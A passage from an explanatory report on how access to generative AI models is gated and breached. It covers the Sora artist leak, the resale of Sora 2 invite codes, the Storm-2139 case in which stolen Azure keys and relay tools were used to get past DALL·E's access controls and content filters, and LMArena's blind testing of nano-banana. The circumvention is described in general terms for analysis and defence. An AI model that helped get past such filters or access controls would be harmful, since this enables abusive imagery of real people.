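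The protesters had also declared that they were not OpenAI's "training data". The system card lists feedback from AI trainers, red teamers and employees among the sources of Sora's training data. It does not mention the artists there, but OpenAI had called at least some of them red teamers, so it is unclear whether their feedback was included.

Free access was also valuable. When OpenAI launched Sora, its most expensive subscription cost $200 a month, so nine months of use would have cost a tester $1,800 at that price. The exchange was decent for an artist who planned to make films with Sora anyway, but poor for one who had joined to influence its design and felt that nobody was listening.

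### The testers who disagreed

Most of the programme's members did not sign the letter, and some rejected it. Anjos, who performs as RAC, told the Washington Post that most of the artists were excited to be involved. According to heise online's *Criticism of OpenAI*, a musician in the programme, evidently Anjos, called the critics a small minority and thought OpenAI was doing everything right.

The Domus artist's rebuttal is more detailed, and it carries more weight because the artist shares many of the protesters' views, including the belief that all generative AI should be open source. The artist objected to the letter's portrayal of testers as naive pawns, called OpenAI's terms "more than fair", and said early access gave testers an edge over other professionals. OpenAI also paid for artists' travel and exhibited their work, which the artist considered valuable for someone who isn't famous.

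The same writer thought the protesters' advice was impractical because professional work with open models requires expensive hardware and technical skill. An artist without them who followed the letter would have to give up AI altogether. A month or two of Sora at $200 a month was the cheapest realistic way to make a video. The writer also accused the protesters of benefiting from access for months and leaving only a few weeks before the release. This may be true of some, but Elwes had joined in October.

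Elwes accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging the backlash from other artists and that being able to break with a large technology company is a privilege. But Elwes argues that artists who accept "crumbs" reduce what everyone can ask for. This argument is common in disputes about unpaid work in the arts, and neither side can prove its case from the Sora programme alone.

It is hard to say how many testers supported the protest. About 20 of the 300 testers (7%) took part, but the silence of the rest doesn't mean they approved of the program. Anyone who spoke out risked losing early access to a valuable tool, and the non-disclosure agreement limited what testers could say. However, the protesters did not show that a larger group supported them, and the testers who lost access because of the leak had an obvious reason not to support them.

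### Security failure or labour dispute

Elwes insists that the protest "wasn't a hack or a leak", because the group only connected OpenAI's servers to a page on Hugging Face. It wasn't a hack, since nobody broke into a computer or stole a password, and OpenAI's servers responded to a valid credential as designed. But most people would call it a leak of access, because OpenAI had given the artists access for their own use and they passed it on to everyone without permission.

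The leak was a security failure in the limited sense that OpenAI's gate did not keep the public out. The company had checked the artists when it invited them, and afterwards it relied on their goodwill. A credential that worked only from a tester's own computer would have blocked this demo, but a tester could still have typed in other people's prompts and posted the results, though much more slowly.

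OpenAI reacted fast, but the three hours it took are probably a poor guide to how quickly it would catch someone else, because the protesters wanted attention. They attached a letter addressed to the company, and journalists and users on X spread the news before the demo closed. If a tester had quietly sold access to a few customers instead, OpenAI would have had to notice the extra traffic by itself.

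A labour dispute caused the leak. The testers who leaked access to Sora gave up their own access to make their point. They had no complaint about Sora's security and gained nothing from the videos. Better technical controls might have forced them to protest in another way, perhaps with the letter alone, but would not have removed the grievance. Better pay might have satisfied some of them, but probably not Elwes, who objected to corporate control of AI in general and hoped to see artists build their own systems.

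Both descriptions are therefore accurate, but the dispute matters more here. The 217 clips, most of them watermarked, did little harm. The damage to OpenAI's relations with artists was more serious, because the programme was partly meant to show that artists liked Sora. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank, told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had started as a company whose research was open to all. According to Tech.co, The Washington Post called the protest unusual because companies tightly control early testers' feedback and harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

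### The launch and what happened to the leakers

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, thirteen days after the leak. There is no good evidence that the leak brought the date forward. The demo was already using the turbo version, the red teamers had been preparing for a release since September, and The Decoder had mentioned reports that a faster model might be coming soon. Thirteen days would also have been very little time to plan the launch of a new product.

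OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes what customers could do with the model. They could do more than visitors to the demo could, but the rules about who could join were tighter.

| | Leaked demo, 26 November | Public launch, 9 December |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone who found the page | Adults with a ChatGPT Plus or Pro subscription, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
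| Longest clip | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 1080p | 1080p |
| Input | Typed descriptions | Text, images and video |
| Allowance | 217 videos among all visitors | Up to 50 videos a month at 480p on Plus, and ten times as much use on Pro |

When OpenAI opened Sora to the public, it let only a small group of early testers upload pictures of people and animate them, because it was still working on protection against deepfakes. All videos carried hidden data that identified them as Sora's, and OpenAI built an internal search tool to help check whether a clip had come from its system. *OpenAI releases Sora text-to-video model in time for holidays* (2024) reported that so many people tried to join on the first day that the website stopped admitting new users.

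The testers' suspension soon mattered less, because after the launch any of them in an eligible country could pay for a subscription. OpenAI had called the pause temporary but did not announce when it ended.

The protesters had also invited the public to sign a petition. Elwes' website links to it but does not give a total, so the size of its support is uncertain. The website is dated 9 December, the day of the launch, and collects essays by the participants.

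No lawsuit or other formal action by OpenAI against the leakers is publicly known. Tech.co speculated that anyone who had broken a non-disclosure agreement might face a legal dispute, and the group declined to answer when Artnet asked whether it feared repercussions. OpenAI's statement to several news organisations defended the programme and did not accuse the artists of breaking a contract. A lawsuit against unpaid artists would have drawn more attention to their complaint. Elwes writes that the leakers forfeited both Sora and any future role in OpenAI's programmes, a penalty they chose and the only one known.

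OpenAI continued to present Sora as a tool for artists. The magazine *Documentary* reports that OpenAI held exclusive screenings of the artists' films for industry executives in New York, Los Angeles and Tokyo. The magazine describes these as a response to the protest, but the open letter had already mentioned screenings for the competition's winners, so OpenAI had planned at least part of this before the leak. In March 2025, OpenAI featured one of the testers, the designer Will Selviz, in a forum session called *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025).

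## The resale of invite codes for the Sora 2 app in 2025

OpenAI chose the testers for the first Sora itself, and a few of them opened the model to the public in protest. When the company released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it gave users codes to invite people of their choice. Within a day, people were selling the codes on eBay. Each buyer got an ordinary account with four more invite codes.

### How people got in

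Sora 2 generates video with matching sound and speech. OpenAI released it in a free iPhone app, also called Sora, where people could make short videos, post them to a feed and put themselves or consenting friends into a scene. OpenAI limited the first rollout to the United States and Canada (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). People there could download the app immediately, but to use it they had to either wait for OpenAI to admit them or enter a code from an existing user.

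Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to admit heavy users of the original Sora and ChatGPT Pro subscribers first, then Plus and Team subscribers, and eventually everyone with a free account. People with an invite code could skip this order. Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite* reported that each user could invite four friends, and compared the scheme to the early days of the social networks Bluesky and Clubhouse.

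### The market on eBay

Briefly's *Sora 2 invite frenzy is leading some people to resell codes* reports that Business Insider found more than 20 completed eBay sales less than a day after the launch, at prices from $10.99 to just under $45. 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay* reports about 20 active listings and 30 completed ones. The reporter paid $12, received a working code a few minutes later, and got four new codes as soon as the account was active. Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand* gives a range of $10 to $45, which looks like Business Insider's figures rounded.

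Besides the eBay listings, 404 Media found dozens of people on Reddit and X who claimed to be selling codes or giving them away. Some sellers wanted payment through an app such as Venmo, and others asked for cryptocurrency. Nobody knows how many of these offers were genuine. People also shared free codes on OpenAI's server on the chat platform Discord, though these went quickly, so buyers were mostly paying to avoid searching for a free one.

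As a joke, somebody built a website that listed all 2.1 billion possible codes for visitors to try at random. The figure is about right. Beebom's *How to Get Sora 2 Invite Code Right Now* describes a code as six letters or digits, which allows 36^6, or roughly 2.18 billion, combinations.

Sora codes sold for less than Bluesky invites had when that app was still closed to the public. Gizmodo found at the time that 41 Bluesky invites had sold on eBay, most for well over $100. Sora codes were probably cheaper because each new account immediately received four more to share.

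OpenAI's terms of use prohibited people from selling or distributing the service, according to Briefly. The company also warned members on Discord that they could not sell codes there and should be wary of direct messages. eBay prohibits sellers from listing software keys they are not authorised to sell. Codes were listed for sale despite these rules. OpenAI would have had trouble identifying sold codes, because buyers and friends who received codes as gifts entered the same kind of code in the same way.

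### How four codes become a million

If one member uses all four codes to bring in four people, and every newcomer does the same, the second round adds 16 people and the third adds 64. Round n adds 4^n people, so the tenth adds 1,048,576. The app then has 1,398,101 members, including the first.

OpenAI started with far more than one member, so it needed fewer rounds. If it had admitted 10,000 people itself, the fourth round alone could have added 2.56 million. BGR's *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now* reports that the app had over a million downloads in less than five days, while people still needed an invitation to use it. Some of the people who downloaded it were presumably still waiting to get in, so it had fewer active members than downloads.

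In practice, people do not use every code. The average number that each member passes on makes an enormous difference after a few rounds.

| Codes used per member, on average | People who join in the tenth round, starting from one member |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 59,049 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |

Resale raises this average. A member with only one interested friend can sell the other three codes to strangers instead of leaving them unused. Resale could therefore add more members than the number of codes sold, but nobody has published the figures needed to measure this.

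A seller could also keep getting new codes indefinitely. 404 Media described someone who sells three codes and uses the fourth to open another account, which comes with four more. After ten rounds, they would have sold 30 codes, for $360 at the price the reporter paid. Many of the sellers the reporter looked up had already sold a handful of codes, which suggested they had obtained more than the four that came with one account.

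The resale cycle depends on how easily one person can open several accounts and how soon each account receives its codes. OpenAI could have slowed it by making new members wait a week for their codes. It could also have issued fewer codes per account, but that would have slowed honest users just as much.

The codes therefore limited how fast the app grew, but did not control who joined. OpenAI chose only the people it admitted directly, and after that anyone in the two countries with an iPhone and $12 could get in. OpenAI intended to admit free users eventually, so it had little reason to keep any of them out for good, and buyers mostly just got in earlier.

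### What OpenAI wanted from the codes

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it was using invitations "to make sure you come in with your friends". The company thought that putting friends into videos was what made the app fun, and that a new member who knew nobody would miss most of it. Resale undermined this aim because people who bought codes from strangers on eBay joined without friends.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives the safety reason for the invitations, listing "limited invitations" as part of a gradual release. As further precautions, OpenAI restricted uploads of images showing realistic people and all video uploads, and placed strict limits on content involving minors. The company said it would learn from how people used Sora 2 and adjust the system. This required a manageable number of users at first, but they did not have to be trustworthy or expert, so OpenAI could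 learn as much from someone who had bought a code as from someone who had received one free.

OpenAI applied the same main safeguards to users who had bought invite codes as to everyone else. Its filters screened prompts and finished videos, including a transcript of the sound. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that every video carried a visible watermark and hidden data about its origin at launch, and that users could appear in other people's videos only if they consented. Teenagers had extra protections, including limits on how long they could scroll.

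In OpenAI's tests, the filters blocked 95.1% of violent and gory content and 99.7% of content about self-harm. The tests used thousands of prompts that red teamers had collected to get past the filters, so the rates for ordinary users would probably be different. More users would still produce more failures, so resale slightly reduced the safety that slower growth provides.

Resale also made it easier to return after a ban. OpenAI could ban one buyer without affecting the rest because each had their own account, whereas visitors to the 2024 demo all shared one credential. But with codes on sale for $12, a banned buyer could open a new account within minutes, unless OpenAI recognised them in some other way. They might also have found a free code, so they did not necessarily need to buy one.

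### Whether resale changed the harms

The first complaints were about copyright. 404 Media described Sora 2's first week as a "copyright infringement free-for-all", with videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. This was mostly due to OpenAI's own policy. At launch, the company left it to rights holders to ask for their material to be removed, as Axios reported, so any user could make such videos, whether OpenAI had admitted them directly or they had bought a code.

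OpenAI announced its first big changes within days, and by the end of the first week users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without getting an error message about a violation. Videos of dead celebrities, including Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the television presenter Mister Rogers, led to a second dispute. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, report that OpenAI reached an agreement with King's family on 16 October to prevent disrespectful depictions of him. Four days later, OpenAI announced another with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. In both disputes, OpenAI changed what the model would make but not the invitation system.

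It is even harder to blame the codes for a third group of videos, which showed women being strangled. 404 Media reported a flood of these Sora videos on 7 November, nine days after OpenAI began letting Americans in without a code. Some may have been made before then, but a stricter check on codes would not have prevented people from making more.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, demanded on 11 November that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. In its letter, the group blamed a rushed release and missing safeguards. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, told Ortutay and O'Brien that OpenAI could have addressed many of the problems through design choices before the release. He also complained that the company responded to outrage from famous people while ordinary women continued to face harassment.

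None of these reports traces a harmful video to a bought code, which would be difficult for an outsider to do because a video doesn't show how its maker joined. Judging by the known numbers, resale probably had a small effect. Even if people bought 3,000 codes, 100 times the 30 completed listings that 404 Media counted, the buyers would equal only 0.3% of the first million downloads. Counting the people whom buyers then invited would raise that share, but many of them would have found a code elsewhere.

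Resale probably added some users during the first week, when the copyright rules were loosest, and some of them will have made videos that OpenAI later blocked. The evidence supports no stronger claim about the effect of resale. Users whom OpenAI admitted directly, and friends who received codes as intended, could make the same material under the same filters, and almost certainly made most of it.

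A gate that kept the number of users low might have made more difference. If OpenAI had limited Sora 2 to a few hundred outside testers for a month, it could have seen what they did with cartoon characters and dead celebrities before a much larger audience did the same. Its staff had used the app for only about a week before the launch. But if Branch is right that the problems were foreseeable, OpenAI could have set stricter rules from the first day without needing testers to find them.

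### The end of the codes and of Sora

OpenAI stopped requiring invite codes for users in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea on 29 October 2025, 29 days after the launch. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* quotes OpenAI's post, which described the change as "limited time only". Developers had already been able to use the model through the Sora 2 API since 6 October, according to TechInformed.

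Reports conflict on whether OpenAI required invite codes again when it released an Android version on 4 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) said users would need one at first. Android Authority's *Sora is finally live on Android, and you don't need an invite* (2025) said there was no waitlist in the United States. The second account is more likely to be right, because it fits OpenAI's post from the previous week, and 9to5Google corrected its article to say that the waitlist was no longer active in certain regions.

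OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora altogether. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and Sora's heavy use of it. Field added in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (2026) that the app did not seem to earn enough to justify the expense, and that industry sources thought the model had fallen behind its competitors. OpenAI said the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics.

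Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, did not regret Sora's closure. He told Field he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons rather than because of real harm, and that the app had taught people to doubt what they saw.

OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Customers who used the model through other companies' products could lose access sooner. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* lists Sora 2 as deprecated from 23 July.

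## Stolen customer keys and the DALL·E service on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its cloud platform Azure. Azure's gate differs from early access because it admits approved customers to a model that is already on the market. By 2024, anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could make images with DALL·E. Microsoft used the gate to identify which customer was responsible for each request, so that it could send a bill or close an account.

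In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, accusing them of using its customers' stolen API keys to make sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. The fullest account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which presents only Microsoft's side. If its allegations are true, the defendants got free use of an expensive service, and their requests appeared under other people's names.

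### The layers around the service

Microsoft classes the Azure OpenAI Service as "Limited Access" and decides who is eligible for it. A customer also needs an Azure account with an accurate name, location and contact details, and must accept Microsoft's customer agreement.

The agreement forbids customers to rent out, lend or sublicense the service, or to work around its technical limits. It makes them responsible for what their users do. A separate code of conduct requires customers to limit what people can enter and generate, watch for fraudulent users, and tell people that the images are artificial. It also bans sexually explicit content. These terms mainly restrain honest customers, because a thief has not agreed to them.

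Each request must then include proof that it comes from a customer, either an API key or a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing identities. The key is a random string of 52 letters and digits. Even without capital letters, that allows 36^52, or about 8 × 10^80, combinations, compared with about two billion for the Sora invite codes. An intruder can't guess a working key, so they have to obtain an existing one. Microsoft advises customers to use Entra ID for finished products, or at least to monitor who has their keys and replace them regularly. But keys are the default for most Azure services, and many customers presumably keep using them.

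Azure's filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each on a four-step scale from safe to high. Customers can adjust some settings, but only those with Microsoft's approval have full control.

The service also rewrites every DALL·E prompt by default. Microsoft says this reduces several risks, including images of public figures and deceptive pictures of political candidates. The customer receives the rewritten prompt along with the image.

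Finally, Microsoft monitors customers for repeated abuse. Software looks at how often an account's prompts and images trigger the filters, and how serious the violations are. Employees can review the flagged material. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually allows an explanation, and can suspend the account. Microsoft keeps prompts and images for up to 30 days for this purpose, except those of approved customers who have turned the monitoring off because they handle confidential data.

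Someone with a stolen key bypasses the eligibility check, the contract and the authentication, because Azure treats their requests as coming from a customer that has already passed them. The filters, the prompt rewriting and the monitoring still apply, but the monitoring tracks customers, so suspicious prompts appear in the records of the company whose key was stolen. Any warning from Microsoft goes to that company, which then has to work out that someone else wrote the prompts.

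### Who allegedly did what

Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into creators, providers and users, though some defendants seem to have had more than one role.

The creators allegedly wrote two programs. The first gave users a simple page for describing an image, so they could use a stolen key without writing code. The second relayed their requests to Azure with the stolen key and saved the images to a rented Amazon server in Virginia. Microsoft alleges that the creators designed this software to help people get past its filters as well as its access controls, and that anyone could obtain the first program from a public website.

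Providers allegedly adapted these tools, ran relays on stolen keys, and resold access. Microsoft says they often offered tiers of service and payment, and gave customers detailed instructions for making prohibited images. The sender of an email to one of Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. The sender was trying to incriminate other people, so this figure is weak evidence.

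Microsoft is suing only seven users, all as "Doe" because it had not identified them. It accuses four of making harmful images, including misogynistic images and non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly gained access in the same way but "did not appear" to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. The complaint does not specify which of the seven users paid a provider. The three who apparently made nothing prohibited most likely wanted an image generator that was free or cheaper than the official one.

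The network allegedly targeted other companies besides Microsoft. One defendant is said to have adapted the relay for Google's cloud service, using what looked like stolen Google keys. Two others allegedly ran versions that worked with several companies' AI services. If one company had blocked its stolen keys, the providers could have sent their customers to another company's models.

### Fifty-three days of misuse

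In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. Its investigators concluded that the keys had been stolen. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated "thousands of harmful images", but gives no exact number. It kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them, and withheld the celebrities' names to protect their privacy. As a result, outsiders cannot check the figure or find out how many requests the filters blocked. Microsoft also alleges at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which is consistent with thousands of images but isn't a count of them.

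Some of the material may have been worse than the complaint suggests. The complaint does not mention children, but slides about the case on the website of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) include them among the targets of abusive images, alongside women, minority groups and celebrities. The slides also report that Microsoft sent abusive images and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

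Microsoft dates the fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, or 53 days. It believes the defendants would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced the customers' credentials. One passage extends the activity to "at least January 2025 DATE", but the stray "DATE" suggests that the lawyers had not finished checking the passage. OpenAI, by contrast, shut down the artists' Sora demo in about three hours.

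Microsoft had good reasons to take longer than OpenAI. The artists announced their leak, and OpenAI could suspend a free test programme without disrupting anyone's business. Microsoft had to find keys whose misuse was mixed with legitimate traffic, and cancelling a key without warning can break a product that relies on it. According to the slides from NCSL, Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers. Even so, 53 days is a long time for a stolen key to keep working, and Microsoft hasn't published a timeline showing when it cancelled each one.

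### How keys get out

Microsoft has given two slightly different accounts of how the network got its keys. In its public post, Microsoft said members had exploited exposed credentials "scraped from public sources". In the complaint, Microsoft said it did not know precisely how the defendants had obtained all the keys, but described a pattern of systematic theft. The two accounts are compatible if the network found some keys in public sources and got the rest another way.

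Keys usually become public by mistake, when a programmer writes one into software and publishes the code without removing it. Thieves run programs that search published code for such keys. They can also take keys from private storage when they break into a company's systems. Microsoft found that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in information from data breaches.

The defendants' requests used up service that customers had paid for, so the customers bore part of the cost. Microsoft shares some responsibility for how useful a lost key was, because it made keys the default authentication method and knew that people sometimes publish them by accident. Some customers may also have been careless. The number of keys Microsoft replaced is a minimum for one network at one company, and does not show how common such exposures are across the industry.

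Accidents can also expose unreleased models. In 2025, KrebsOnSecurity, a news site about computer crime, reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had published a key to unreleased xAI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was closer to a failure of early access than the Azure case, although it involved no tester programme. A developer's own key may give access to whatever its staff are working on, rather than only what one customer has bought. There is also no outside customer who might notice an unexpected bill.

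After the Azure thefts, Microsoft added security alerts for customers, strengthened its filters and built new internal tools to detect fraud. The slides from NCSL also mention a new API key management requirement in Microsoft's development process. These responses are sensible, but the slides give no figures on how well they work. Making keys expire sooner would also help, since it would limit the damage from thefts that nobody notices.

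### The seven legal claims

Microsoft makes seven claims against different groups of defendants. Four of them cover the three users who are not accused of making prohibited images.

| Legal claim | What Microsoft alleges | Covers those three users? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | The defendants entered protected computers without authorisation and caused damage and loss. | Yes |
| Circumvention of technical protection | They used stolen keys and manipulated requests to get past the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software. | Yes |
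| Trafficking in circumvention technology | They made or supplied tools designed mainly to get past those controls. | No |
| Trademark | They made or distributed harmful images with hidden data naming Microsoft, which could mislead people about its involvement. | No |
| Racketeering | They ran a continuing criminal enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials. | No |
| Trespass | They used Microsoft's computers without permission and placed a burden on them. | Yes |
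| Interference with contract | They knowingly disrupted Microsoft's agreements with customers by draining the customers' accounts. | Yes |

Microsoft therefore treats unauthorised access as a wrong in itself, whatever the user makes with the model. Someone who used a stolen key to generate a picture of a cat could face the same computer-fraud claim as someone who generated pornography. The pornography could also harm the people depicted, but the law on access protects the owner of the computers and does little for those people.

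The computer-fraud claim looks the most straightforward. Microsoft has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It counts months of work by its staff and lawyers, and says the stolen service alone was worth more than $5,000. If Microsoft can prove that the defendants knew the keys were stolen, the defendants will struggle to argue that they had permission. The Sora leak would have been a harder case. OpenAI had given the artists their credential, so a court would first have had to decide whether the artists could authorise the visitors to their page.

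The circumvention claims are easier to dispute. They rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical controls on copyrighted works. The works here are Microsoft's programs for handling requests and filtering content, not the images. A defendant could reply that using a genuine key, even a stolen one, is the ordinary way to get access and not a bypass. Microsoft answers that the defendants also manipulated their requests and interfered with the normal operation of its filters.

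Instead of proving its actual losses, Microsoft could ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. For the 2,500 acts it alleges, that comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million. Microsoft makes the same demand for trafficking in the technology.

The trademark claim arises from the hidden data that Azure attaches to each DALL·E image to record its origin. On an abusive image, this data links Microsoft's name to the abuse. The defendants' system could allegedly remove the data and substitute its own, so the claim concerns images that still carried Microsoft's name.

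Racketeering law lets Microsoft seek triple damages and treat people in different countries as parts of one enterprise. Microsoft accuses the defendant who allegedly built the relay for Google's cloud only of racketeering and trafficking in circumvention technology. It does not accuse him of entering its own computers.

None of the seven claims depends on DALL·E being a released product, so a developer could apparently bring most of them against someone who used a stolen key to reach a private preview. The trademark claim would be the main exception if the preview's images did not name the developer.

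### The seized website and the named defendants

The case began in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the Amazon server and the organisations that manage .org and .net web addresses were in Virginia. The original complaint was under seal until January, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a note by the law firm Akin. The defendants therefore had no public warning before Microsoft acted.

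A judge let Microsoft seize a website it considered essential to the scheme. Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, a spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also let Microsoft start gathering evidence sooner than usual and preserve data at the companies that hosted parts of the network.

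Microsoft had used this approach before. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, written from Microsoft's side, describes how the company finds the web and internet addresses that criminals use to control malicious software and bases its lawsuits on them. It can sue before it knows who the operators are. In the Azure case, Microsoft had already replaced the stolen keys before it sued, so the seizure did little to protect those customers. It was more useful for identifying the people behind the relays and making it harder for them to use the next batch of keys.

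The lawsuit alarmed the network. Microsoft reported that members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some began to blame each other. Others published personal information about the company's lawyers, including photographs. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to accuse someone else. These reactions show that people were afraid of being identified. Microsoft considers them evidence of a powerful deterrent, but some members may have moved to a less visible channel.

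On 27 February 2025, Microsoft asked to amend its complaint and named four defendants. It accuses Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran, of controlling the image program, its website and stolen keys. Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam allegedly had relays for Azure and other AI services. Microsoft accuses Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong of adapting the relay for Google's cloud.

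Microsoft had also identified someone in Illinois who allegedly had access to the relay software. It dropped its civil claims against this person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reported that the company was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad.

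No final judgment in the case is publicly known. Law360 lists the case under the amended complaint's shorter range of unnamed defendants, which suggests that the court accepted the amendment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations that runs to June 2026, mentions the court order but no arrest or conviction. It reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have included any arrests or convictions in this one.

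The lawsuit may end in a default judgment, which lets a plaintiff win when the other side does not respond. The same court granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction in an earlier case against two unidentified people (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order*, 2021). A default judgment could give Microsoft lasting control over the seized website, but collecting money from someone in Iran would be much harder. In its list, Microsoft credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue, but in the complaint it warned that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more keys.

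## Third-party sites that offer a model before or beyond its official release

Some third-party sites advertise models that the public can't get yet, or can't get in certain countries. Some of these sites have the developer's permission, some use someone else's account, and some don't have the model at all. By contrast, the relays in the Azure case sold access to a model that Microsoft's customers could already buy.

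This happened with two well-known models. In August 2025, Google let the public try an image model on a comparison site without saying whose it was, and within two days someone had registered web addresses containing its codename. In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0 in China and then delayed its release elsewhere, while other companies advertised it abroad.

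### Blind comparison on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. In its battle mode, a user enters a prompt, receives results from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names right after the vote and then draws a new pair. Only votes cast before the user sees the names count towards the ranking.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method assigns each AI model a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a model that leads another by D points is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their battles.

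Google entered its model under the name "nano-banana". LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* reports that it led by 171 points, the largest lead in the site's history. Under the site's rating formula, a lead of that size means voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 73% of the time.

Marini (2026) writes in Google's own account, *How Nano Banana got its name*, that teams submit unfinished models to get early signs of their performance and feedback from real people. They use codenames because the models are still changing. Hiding the names also keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. A product manager came up with "Nano Banana" at 2:30 in the morning by combining two of her nicknames, because the team had to submit something.

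Arena's rules favour developers who want to experiment. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, Arena gives an unreleased model an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes, shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model. The developer may withdraw the model sooner, and also receives data from users' conversations that it can use to improve the model. Poor results never appear in the public ranking. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests and just over 400 public models, so this testing is a routine stage of development.

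Developers may also test several variants of a model. After 1,000 votes against an equal opponent, chance alone typically moves a score by about 11 points in either direction, so a company that tests ten equally good variants and releases the one with the highest score will tend to get a score that is too high. To address this, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

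LMArena counted more than 2.5 million votes for nano-banana during testing, 2,500 times the minimum for a rating, so chance hardly affected its score. Google could have ended the test much earlier if it had only wanted a score, but the longer run gave it more feedback and a lot of free publicity.

### An exposure Google chose

Google's nano-banana model appeared on LMArena on 12 August 2025, according to a domain-name ruling published by ADR Forum. *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* (Fortin, Vernade and colleagues, 2025) announced it under its official name on 26 August. The public could use the unreleased model for the two weeks in between because Google had chosen to put it there, not because it had leaked, and Google could remove it at any time.

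Creative Bloq noted that nano-banana was missing from the list of models users could choose and appeared only sometimes in anonymous match-ups between two models. Anyone who wanted it had to keep starting match-ups until it appeared. By contrast, every visitor to the artists' Sora demo in 2024 knew which model they were using.

This arrangement puts few limits on who can use a model but strictly limits how they can use it. Google did not vet the voters as it would have vetted selected testers. But LMArena controlled access to the model, and users never received a credential they could share or sell. Because models are drawn at random, it is also awkward to use a particular one for paid work or for producing abusive images in bulk.

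An anonymous public test can release a large number of outputs. Users must have seen at least 2.5 million results from nano-banana during its test, compared with the 217 videos made in the Sora leak. Google could not have recalled those images if the model had a dangerous flaw, so such a test is a poor place to look for serious safety problems for the first time.

Google made little effort to hide its involvement. PetaPixel's *Is a Tech Giant Behind Mysterious AI Image Generator* (2025) reported on 21 August that the head of product for Google AI Studio posted a banana emoji and a colleague replied with a picture of a banana. The company did not answer Business Insider's questions. Marini later described the posts as a tease.

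### The nano-banana lookalikes

BGR's *Mysterious Nano-Banana AI Image Generator Goes Viral* reported in August that LMArena's anonymous battles were the only way to use the model. A few days earlier, Design Compass' *Nano Banana, a mystery AI model with overwhelming performance* (2025) had reported that another platform also offered "limited opportunities" to try it. The Design Compass article gives no sign that anyone checked this claim, which was probably false. Google has never mentioned a second outlet for the test, and another site could not have provided nano-banana on demand without Google's help.

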